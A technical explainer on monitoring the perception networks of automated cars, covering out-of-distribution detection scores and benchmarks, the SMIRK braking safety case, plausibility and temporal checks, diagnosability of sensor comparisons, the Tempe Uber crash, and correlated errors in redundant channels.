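An input can be out of distribution (OOD) because it belongs to a class the network doesn't have, like the 20 sign, or because a known class appears in a new form, like a 30 sign in fog. Most research on OOD detection concerns new classes.

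### From an image to an alarm

An OOD detector computes one number for each image and raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold. Many detectors need no retraining because they use the class scores or the features in the second-to-last layer, which the classifier computes anyway.

The energy score uses the class scores:

energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

In the earlier example, a clear 30 sign produced scores of 6, 3 and 1, and an unfamiliar 20 sign produced 1, −2 and −4. Softmax gave both a confidence of 0.947, but the energy score preserves the difference between them. The 30 sign has an energy of −6.05 and the 20 sign has an energy of −1.05, and inputs with higher energy are more suspect.

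The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image's features, f, are from the average features of the nearest class, μ:

distance = smallest value over all classes of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the distance is the sum of (deviation ÷ standard deviation)² over all features. A deviation of 2 adds 4 if the feature's standard deviation is 1, and 16 if it is 0.5.

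The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the data:

distance = length of (f − features of the k-th closest training image)

CANARY uses a version of this score that searches only the predicted class. The usual version searches all classes, so the car has to store features from the whole training set.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features with class scores. Like CANARY, it removes the main directions of variation and measures the residual. It then treats the length of the residual as the score of an imaginary extra class:

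ViM = e^(α × residual length) ÷ (e^(α × residual length) + sum of e^(score) over the real classes)

Engineers choose α so that the extra class's average score on training images equals the average top score of the real classes. Suppose both signs have the same typical residual, which gives the extra class a score of 6. ViM is then 0.49 for the clear 30 sign and 0.99 for the 20 sign.

Setting the threshold requires only images of known signs. The team can run the detector on 10,000 new photographs of these signs and set the threshold so that the 500 highest scores exceed it. This fixes the alarm rate on normal inputs at 5%, but it doesn't show how many foreign signs the detector will catch.

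### What FPR95 measures

The standard metric for detecting inputs unlike the training data is FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) count an accepted familiar image as a true positive and an accepted foreign image as a false positive. FPR95 is therefore the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when it flags 5% of familiar ones. The network that Hein and colleagues tested on house numbers had an FPR95 of 78%. A network always misclassifies inputs from classes it has no label for, so for those inputs FPR95 is the share of failures that the detector misses.

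Other papers reverse the definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, treats foreign images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of foreign ones. The two definitions can give different figures for the same detector, so a team should check which one a paper uses before copying a number into a worksheet.

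Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three collections of images unlike their training data. The average FPR95 was 66.5% with softmax confidence as the score and above 60% with energy and two similar scores. The largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, still missed 56% of the images in the hardest collection with softmax confidence and 45% to 47% with the other scores. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another missed at least 95% of the examples from a different dataset, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

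A false alarm rate of 5% is also too high for a car. At ten frames per second, it means one alarm every two seconds on average when every input is familiar. If the detector checks each sign only once and one sign in 1,000 is foreign, 10,000 signs produce about 500 false alarms. With an FPR95 of 66.5%, the detector catches only three or four of the ten foreign signs.

### Easy and hard foreign classes

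The results depend heavily on how much the inputs differ from the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues class handwritten digits and house numbers as easy to detect, and photographs of other everyday objects as hard. The table shows each detection score's AUROC for distinguishing these images from ones like the training data. The ASH method simplifies the features before the network computes its class scores.

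| Score | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-10, easy | ImageNet, hard | ImageNet, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method is best on every dataset; ASH has the best results in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On hard ImageNet classes, most of the specialised scores do no better than softmax confidence. Under the bell-curve assumption, ASH would miss about 71% of hard foreign images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 22% of easy ones. The best AUROC on the hard classes, 0.822, came from combining ASH with a network trained on artificially altered photographs. For most detectors, AUROC falls by more than 0.10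 if the test also counts changed images of known classes as normal.

The gap between the easy and hard ImageNet test sets partly comes from the benchmark's design, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how well detectors had performed on them. A team can't assume that the foreign objects on its roads will be easy to detect.

Faults in older test sets distorted results in both directions. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein reported in 2023 that in some collections meant to exclude ImageNet's classes, more than half the images showed an object from one of those classes, so a detector lost marks for correctly accepting them. They assembled a cleaner set by hand, NINCO, whose 5,879 images are among the hard ones in the table. Zhang and colleagues likewise removed 1,203 overlapping images from one older set and 1,305 from another.

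Other faults made detectors look better than they were. Two popular image sets contained obvious image-processing artefacts, so a detector could score well by detecting the artefacts alone. Several earlier papers also reported results for detectors tuned on the same foreign images used in the final test.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A network can read an unfamiliar input correctly or misread a familiar one. The table divides 10,000 invented sign readings, 200 of them wrong, into groups and shows what a perfect OOD detector would do with each.

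| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Clear 30 sign read as 30: 9,620 accepted | Dirty 30 sign, like many in training, read as 80: 80 silent failures |
| Unfamiliar input | 30 sign in a new typeface read as 30: 180 false alarms | 20 sign read as 30: 120 caught |

This detector flags every unfamiliar sign and no familiar ones, yet its missed-failure rate is 40%. Improving OOD detection cannot lower that rate, because the missed failures are all on familiar inputs.

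Guérin, Delmas and colleagues measured this limit in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine kinds of OOD data: three sets of new classes, three image changes such as blur, and three types of deliberate attack. They used two networks for each pairing, which gave 54 tests. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it accepted. In most tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of errors, and it missed more for the other kinds of OOD data.

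The 7% depends on how many foreign images are in the test. Suppose the sign reader misreads 2% of familiar signs and every foreign one. If half of all signs are foreign, a perfect OOD detector misses only about 2% of all errors. If one sign in 1,000 is foreign, 10,000 signs produce about 200 errors on familiar signs and 10 on foreign ones, so the same detector misses 95% of the errors. A test with many foreign images can therefore make an OOD detector look much more useful than it would be on an ordinary road.

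Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. As they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by increasing amounts, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar images on that scale is arbitrary. They propose judging a monitor by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. Jaeger and colleagues similarly object that researchers often promise to detect a classifier's failures but test only whether their method detects outliers.

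The choice of test affects which monitor looks best. In the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs. Shin and Kim note the reverse for Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which rank a classifier's own errors less well than softmax confidence does.

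Guérin and colleagues suggest fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network gets right. Engineers usually fit it to all the training images, which trains the monitor to treat the ones the network gets wrong as normal. Leaving those images out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were justified.

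Later work has adopted the distinction between OOD inputs and inputs the model gets wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions whether or not the input is OOD, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for detecting model errors. The terminology isn't settled, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an input that does not activate the internal features the network relies on. Such an input can look valid, and the network can still give a confident answer.

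### The argument that these methods answer the wrong question

Guérin and colleagues doubt that detecting inputs unlike the training data is enough. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool even for detecting such inputs, because its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes familiar inputs from everything else.

In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was then shown dogs. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three classes it was trained on with an AUROC of only 0.537.

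Even when the features contain the necessary information, the detector has no way of selecting the useful ones. Li and colleagues selected the most useful features using the foreign images, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped detect one foreign collection made detection of others worse, and in use the team doesn't know what the next foreign input will look like.

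Scores based on the network's output have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which training class is right. A photograph of several familiar objects makes the network uncertain even though it resembles the training data. Networks were also so confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures that the scores detected them no better than chance.

Ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not solve the problem, because this uncertainty shrinks with more training data even though inputs unlike that data still exist. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a last-layer Laplace approximation became worse at detecting such inputs as the training set grew.

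The most direct way to detect foreign inputs is to add an "anything else" class during training, but this works only if the examples in that class resemble the foreign inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of foreign images. It improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on changed images of known classes by more than 10 percentage points.

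OOD detection has a reasonable defence. When inputs belong to new classes, every correct flag also prevents an error, as the results of Guérin and colleagues confirm. Zhang and colleagues see OOD detection as a way to catch unexpected anomalies in safety-critical systems. They found that a network pretrained on a large, varied collection detected OOD inputs better in every comparison than one trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining generally helps. In their tests on the hardest collection, a classifier trained on both familiar and foreign features reached an AUROC of almost 0.95 with the largest network. The features therefore contained most of the necessary information, although no available detector could use all of it.

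The criticism seems right about what the scores measure, but they can still be useful. A team that expects particular foreign objects can test whether a score detects them, though the result is only weak evidence about other objects.

### Density models and the limits of learning

Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar images, even though they learn how the training images themselves are distributed. They give each image a likelihood, which should be low for images unlike the training data. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the kinds of images they had learned from.

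A simplified model shows how this is possible. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each is drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood of an image then falls as the sum of its squared pixel values rises. This sum is about 3,072 for a typical familiar image and about 768 for a foreign image with half the contrast. The foreign image therefore gets a much higher likelihood, although hardly any familiar image has so little contrast. A uniform image with every pixel value at 0 would get the highest likelihood.

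Real generative models are more complex, but they too can respond to the wrong properties. Li and colleagues explain that one common type focuses on relationships between neighbouring pixels rather than on what the image shows. They also found that a modern image generator could often reconstruct textures it had never trained on and failed badly at recognising them as unfamiliar.

A more accurate model of the familiar data doesn't necessarily improve detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for foreign ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but it would give only 0.08 if the foreign inputs were centred on −2. The familiar data are the same in both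 cases, so the team can't use them to decide which rule to use.

In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. No method that learns only from familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every kind of foreign data, and overlap between familiar and foreign data can be enough to prevent this. They also identified more restricted settings in which learning is possible. The result rules out a detector that works for anything the car might meet, but leaves open a useful one for a well-defined task.

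Measurement has a similar limit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) notes that a team can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on familiar data but has no representative sample of unfamiliar data. The team can therefore compare detectors on chosen foreign datasets but can't measure their absolute detection rates.

Simpler checks can be easier to quantify. In the same paper's example, a network is approved only for use in Germany. If half of all use outside the approved conditions happens abroad, and a location check catches 99% of that half, the check alone detects 49.5% of all use outside the approved conditions. The estimate still depends on the assumed share of use abroad, but the team can examine that assumption with data on where people drive.

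### An OOD monitor in a safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case that relies on an OOD monitor. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, the monitor checks the part of the image showing the object before the car brakes.

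The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learned from SMIRK's training images, so it should reconstruct pedestrians well and other objects poorly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection and the car does not brake. This is meant to prevent sudden braking for harmless objects, but it also means the car will not brake for a pedestrian the monitor wrongly rejects.

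Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The foreign objects were simple shapes such as pyramids.

| | Network alone | With monitor | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | At most 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | At most 7% |

The monitor rejected every simple shape, and without it SMIRK would not have met the limit on false detections. But it also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. On the developers' own test images, the number rose only from 173 to 193, so even in a simulator the monitor's false-alarm rate differed greatly between sets of images.

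The monitor's errors were also unevenly distributed among men, women and children. Across all distances, it wrongly rejected 2,762 pedestrians, of whom 2,546 were men, 203 were children and 13 were women. SMIRK still met its requirement because the overall rate of 3.2% was below the 7% limit, but that rate doesn't show the difference between groups.

Borg and colleagues accepted more missed pedestrians partly because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian but can do little about a car that brakes by itself. Wrong rejections are more serious in SMIRK than in most perception systems because once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it in all later frames. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking altogether.

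This did not happen in the tests of the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape, either in the 13 planned scenarios or when the testers varied them at random.

The monitor could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians within 10 metres, so Borg and colleagues switched it off at that range. They also warn that their foreign examples are limited evidence, because only scripted objects appear on the simulator's roads. The monitor's perfect record covers only a few geometric shapes, and no test included a deer or a plastic bag blowing across the road.

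## Plausibility and consistency checks

A dirty 30 sign that looks exactly like an 80 can get past every detector discussed so far, because those detectors all depend on what networks learned from training images. The car often has other information, such as a map that lists the street's limit as 30 or a reading of the same sign as a 30 half a second earlier. A plausibility check tests the network's output against a rule based on such information and raises an alarm if the output breaks the rule.

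### Five checks for the sign reader

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | Error that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A list of legal limits | A reading of 38 | 80 for a 30 sign |
| Physics | The size of real signs and the car's own speed | A "sign" that moves along with the traffic | A wrong number on a real roadside sign |
| Time | Readings from several frames | 30, then 80, then 30 again | 80 in every frame, or "no sign" in every frame |
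| Map | The car's position and a current map | 80 on a street mapped as 30 | 80 at roadworks where the map still says 80 |
| Other tasks | A second output, such as the type of road | 80 on a residential street | 50 for a 30 sign on the same street |

The range check is easy to run but catches few errors. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition* tested a sign reader in 2009 on about 150 minutes of French driving, and *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) lists the 12 speed limits on the signs the car passed: every multiple of ten from 10 to 90, plus 45, 110 and 130. If a network misreads the first digit of a 30 sign, it therefore outputs another legal limit, which the check accepts. The check would still have caught the limits of 15 and 100 mph that cars displayed in the British road tests.

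A physical check could reject a speed-limit sticker on a lorry's tailgate. A roadside sign grows in the image because the car approaches it at the car's own speed, whereas the sticker stays roughly the same size while the car follows the lorry. The check would miss a sticker on a parked lorry, because the car approaches it just as it would a roadside sign.

Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, apply physical checks to roadside sensors that track vehicles. One check reduces the weight of an object reported from outside a sensor's field of view. For the sensor's range alone, the factor is

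weight = e^(−distance beyond the range ÷ half the range)

If a radar with a range of 100 metres reports an object at 150 metres, the weight is e^(−1), or 0.37. The weight falls gradually because tracking software may legitimately keep following an object that has just left the field of view. A low weight makes the system treat the object's existence as unknown, which is safer than concluding that nothing is there.

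Physical checks are better at removing false objects than at finding missed ones. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022) describes a module that checks the boxes a network draws around cars and removes implausible ones. The module significantly reduced false detections, but it has no box to check when the network misses a car. A filter like this can also remove the box around a real car, just as SMIRK's monitor rejected real pedestrians.

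Engineers have long combined sign readers with maps, as in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010). Comparing the two can be misleading at roadworks. Suppose the map gives a limit of 80 and a temporary sign shows 30. The check raises a false alarm if the network reads the sign correctly, but the failure is silent if the network reads 80, because that matches the map.

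Comparing the outputs of two tasks can reveal some missed signs. A second network could look for any round sign with a red ring, without reading the number. If it finds one while the sign reader outputs "no sign", at least one of them is wrong. The check is weaker if both tasks use the same features, because mud on the sign may then cause both to miss it.

### How much a rule can catch

A check detects only errors that break its rule, which puts a ceiling on its value:

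diagnostic coverage ≤ share of dangerous errors that break the rule

Diagnostic coverage can be lower than this share because the car must also respond safely in time.

Combining checks helps less than one would expect from their separate detection rates. Suppose the map comparison catches 120 of the sign reader's 200 errors, and a check for flipping readings catches 50, including 40 of those 120. Together they catch 130, or 65%. Adding the two percentages would give 85%, and treating the checks as independent would give 70%. The team can find the correct figure only by running both checks on the same labelled errors.

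Writing more rules doesn't remove the limit on what these checks can detect. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that rules can only partly specify a category such as "pedestrian", which is a reason to train a network from examples. Most checks therefore test related properties, such as an object's size or speed, and a wrong output can pass all of them.

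### Model assertions

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), Kang, Raghavan and colleagues adapted assertions, a common software technique, to neural networks. A model assertion is a short piece of code that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means no alarm. They wrote six assertions of at most 60 lines each and inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each one.

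| Assertion | Rule | Alarms that revealed a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle must not vanish briefly and return | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle must not appear only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes must not overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Boxes from camera and laser scanner must match | 98% |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm classification must not change and change back within 30 seconds | 100% |
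| News | A face must keep its identity, gender and hair colour within a scene | 100% |

These percentages are precision, the share of alarms that are justified. Even if all 50 sampled alarms were justified, about 6% of all alarms could still be false. Kang and colleagues did not measure how many errors the assertions missed, so the results can't support a monitoring rating (M). For example, an assertion that flags 10 of 200 errors and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a missed-failure rate of 95%.

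The assertions caught errors that a confidence threshold would miss. In street video, some errors had confidence scores at the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a threshold high enough to reject them would also have rejected about 94% of the boxes. For flicker, the confidence came from the surrounding frames, because a missing box has no score.

Time-based assertions need a high frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker check on one driving dataset because it contained only two frames per second, too few to distinguish a brief detection failure from a car that had moved out of view.

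Alarms can also help improve the network. When a vehicle vanished for a frame, the software inferred its box from neighbouring frames and used it as a training label. Training on 1,000 frames labelled this way, 750 of them chosen because the flicker check had raised an alarm, increased the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

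Retraining of this kind, like averaging in an ensemble, can make the system safer while increasing the share of failures that a check misses, so the team should measure the check again after every retraining.

### Monitoring over time

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that software can check a rule automatically. For the sign reader, a rule might be

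always (if the reading changes to a new limit, it keeps that value for the next 5 frames)

At ten frames per second, a reading that changes back after two frames breaks the rule within 0.2 seconds. A correct reading needs half a second to satisfy it. If the cruise control waits that half second before adopting a new limit, the check can stop a brief misreading before it affects the car's speed.

Many useful rules depend on facts that a camera does not measure directly, such as whether a sign applies to the car's own lane. Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, note that extracting such facts often requires additional learned modules, which can be slow, brittle and poorly matched to the intended meaning. They instead apply temporal rules directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from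 its input. In robot manipulation tasks, the monitor's results closely matched the true state of the scene. However, the embeddings are also learned, so this check is less independent of neural networks than a check against a map or a list of legal limits.

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* also learns its rules from data, but they are fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be true to a degree. Because people can inspect the rules, an engineer can reject one that makes no sense, though according to the paper, the monitor often classifies conditions imperfectly.

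A monitor can also learn warning signs from a network's internal activity over several frames, without explicit rules. *TRIM* (2026) tests this approach on 3D object detection and reports how many false alarms the best version raises while catching most failures.

| Missed-failure rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 20% | 50.2% |
| 10% | 64.2% |
| 5% | 75.9% |

Using several frames helped only slightly. The matching single-frame monitor had a false-alarm rate of 53.5% when it missed 20% of failures. Both monitors raise too many false alarms for a car to brake or hand over control each time, so they are more suitable for choosing recordings for engineers to review.

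### Finding the faulty module

If the camera reads a speed limit of 80 and the map lists 30, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. A third source, such as limits recently reported by other cars, may identify the faulty one. If only the camera is wrong, it disagrees with both the map and the reports, which agree with each other. But if the camera and the map both wrongly give 80, they agree with each other, and the correct reports appear to be faulty.

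*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) describes this limit with a concept from computers whose processors test one another. A system is t-diagnosable if its tests can always identify every faulty component, provided that no more than t are faulty. When the tests compare pairs of components and two faulty ones may agree,

t ≤ (number of components − 1) ÷ 2

Two sources therefore give t = 0, because a disagreement shows that a fault exists but not which source is faulty. Three sources, compared in all three pairs, give t = 1.

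Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied the idea to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Apollo's camera, laser scanner, radar and fusion software each produce a list of obstacles. Eighteen tests compare the lists in pairs, checking whether they contain the same number of obstacles and whether matching obstacles are less than 2.5 metres apart and have the same class. The system has 16 possible failure modes, and the number that can always be identified depends on how reliable the tests are.

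| Assumption about each test | Simultaneous failures it can always identify |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever anything it checks is faulty | Up to 5 |
| May pass if everything it checks is faulty | Up to 3 |
| May pass if anything it checks is faulty | 0 |

Antonante and colleagues describe the tests in the last row as the easiest to build. The second row accounts for two classifiers trained on similar data giving the same wrong label. A team that reports a diagnosability of 5 is therefore assuming that its tests never miss a fault, which it needs to prove.

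Detecting that something is wrong is easier than identifying the cause. A simple monitor that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right in 147 of 165 test cases from deliberately difficult scenes. Most of the monitors in the study had a missed-failure rate below 20%, and more than 90% of their alarms were justified. That precision would probably be lower on ordinary roads, where failures are rarer. A statistical method was better at identifying the faulty outputs, but it found only 67% of the active failure modes. It was also worse at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

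In another scenario, these comparisons fail because two sensors make the same error. A deer crosses the road, and the radar detects it but the camera does not. The mismatch triggers an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needs only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then moves out of the radar's field of view and into the laser scanner's, but both the scanner and the camera miss it. Their lists match, so every test passes and the alarm stops until the radar detects the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would store the earlier detection and treat the deer's disappearance as unlikely.

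### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
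| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

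A rule that flags an object when its class changes and then changes back would have raised an alarm 4.2 seconds before impact, when the sequence of classes reached vehicle, other, vehicle. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. The alarm would have come early enough for the car to stop, because it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact.

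A physical rule could have used the same evidence more directly by checking that an object predicted to stay still did not move. The pedestrian kept walking, so her position repeatedly contradicted the prediction. Either rule would have needed the object's history across changes of class, which the path prediction ignored.

The NTSB's reconstruction doesn't show how often harmless objects changed class in the same way, so the false-alarm rate of such a rule is unknown. Uber was already worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, giving the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and didn't alert the operator until that second had passed. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, looked up about one second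 before impact.

An uncertain alarm can justify gentle braking even when it doesn't justify an emergency stop. If the car had slowed at 2 metres per second squared from 4.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of impact about 1.3 seconds later, at about 20 mph instead of 39. At walking pace, the pedestrian would have moved nearly two metres further in those extra 1.3 seconds. Slowing gently for a harmless object does little harm, so the team could accept a higher false-alarm rate for this response than for an emergency stop.

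Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, which corrects the prediction instead of just flagging the inconsistency. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. That version also contained other improvements, so the replay doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

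## Redundant models, sensors and human reviewers

A plausibility check misses errors that satisfy its rule, such as a 30 sign read as a 50 on a residential street. To catch these errors, the car can use a second channel that processes the same scene separately, with an alarm that sounds if the two answers differ. The second channel can be another network, a network with its own sensor, or a person. If both channels misread the 30 sign as a 50, the failure is silent.

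### How often two channels err together

Give each channel a 1 when it is wrong and a 0 when it is right. The covariance of these two numbers is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only when both channels are wrong, so

probability that both are wrong = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

covariance = ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the channels' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0. If both error rates are 1%, the covariance is 0.0099 × ρ. The table applies the formula to 10,000 sign readings, of which each channel gets 100 wrong.

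| Correlation | Both channels wrong | Share of the first channel's errors | False alarms (only the second channel wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 31% | 69 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60% | 40 |

If the channels give the same wrong answer whenever both err, the comparison misses every shared error. In that case, diagnostic coverage falls from 99% when errors are independent to about 69% when their correlation is 0.3, even if every alarm gets a safe and timely response. Correlation also reduces false alarms, so if the comparison rarely alerts the driver, the reason may be that the two channels tend to make the same errors.

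Two wrong answers can also differ. If one network reads the 30 sign as an 80 and the other reads it as a 50, the comparison still raises an alarm. Therefore

missed-failure rate = share of errors that both channels make × share of those with the same wrong answer

If two channels give the same wrong answer in 60% of their shared errors, the missed-failure rate at a correlation of 0.3 is 0.31 × 0.60, or about 18%. This reduction doesn't apply to missed objects, because when both channels miss a pedestrian, their outputs always match.

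### Independently written software

Engineers met this problem long before neural networks, when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs written separately from one missile defence specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as they would have if failures were independent, and up to eight failed at once.

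Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation a year earlier: some inputs are hard for everyone. They defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs written independently,

probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

Suppose that 5% of signs are dirty, and that a network misreads 20% of dirty signs and no clean ones, so its overall error rate is 1%. Two such networks both misread 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2% of all signs, which is 20 times the rate for independent errors. Comparing their outputs can therefore miss 20% of either network's errors, even though neither network influences the other.

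*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls the correlation of software failures a robust result that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated. ISO 26262 nevertheless lists diverse design among its mechanisms for detecting software errors. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that makers of learned components can achieve this diversity by varying the kind of model and the training data.

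### Which differences between networks help

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested both suggestions on pairs of small image classifiers. Adding a layer to one network or changing its weight initialization shifted the correlation by at most about 0.01. Training the networks on separate data had a larger effect. The last column of the table is calculated from the joint-error formula.

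| Images | Training data | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten letters | Separate | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |

With separate data, the share of one network's errors that the other also made fell from 74% to 62% on the letters. But each network made more errors, so the number of shared errors stayed the same on the letters and rose on CIFAR-10. A team that looked only at the missed-failure rate would see an improvement on both datasets.

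The correlation also depended on how certain the networks were. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the combined entropy of the two predictions. With separate data, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.27 in the least certain group and 0.99 in the most certain one. Some of the confident shared errors may come from wrong labels. Still, a second network of this type helps least with confident errors, which a confidence threshold also misses.

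Engineers can train networks to avoid repeating each other's mistakes by adding a penalty when one network favours the other's wrong answer. On letters, a moderate penalty reduced the correlation between the networks' errors to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

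Larger differences in design can do more than an extra layer. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied N-version machine learning, which combines answers from several models or inputs. They ran object detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted missed objects and false detections as errors. The table shows the results of adding a second channel to the YOLOv8n detector.

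| Second channel | Both wrong | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | – |
| Same network, camera 30 cm to the left | 15.5% | 8% |
| YOLOv5n, a related network | 15.6% | 9% |
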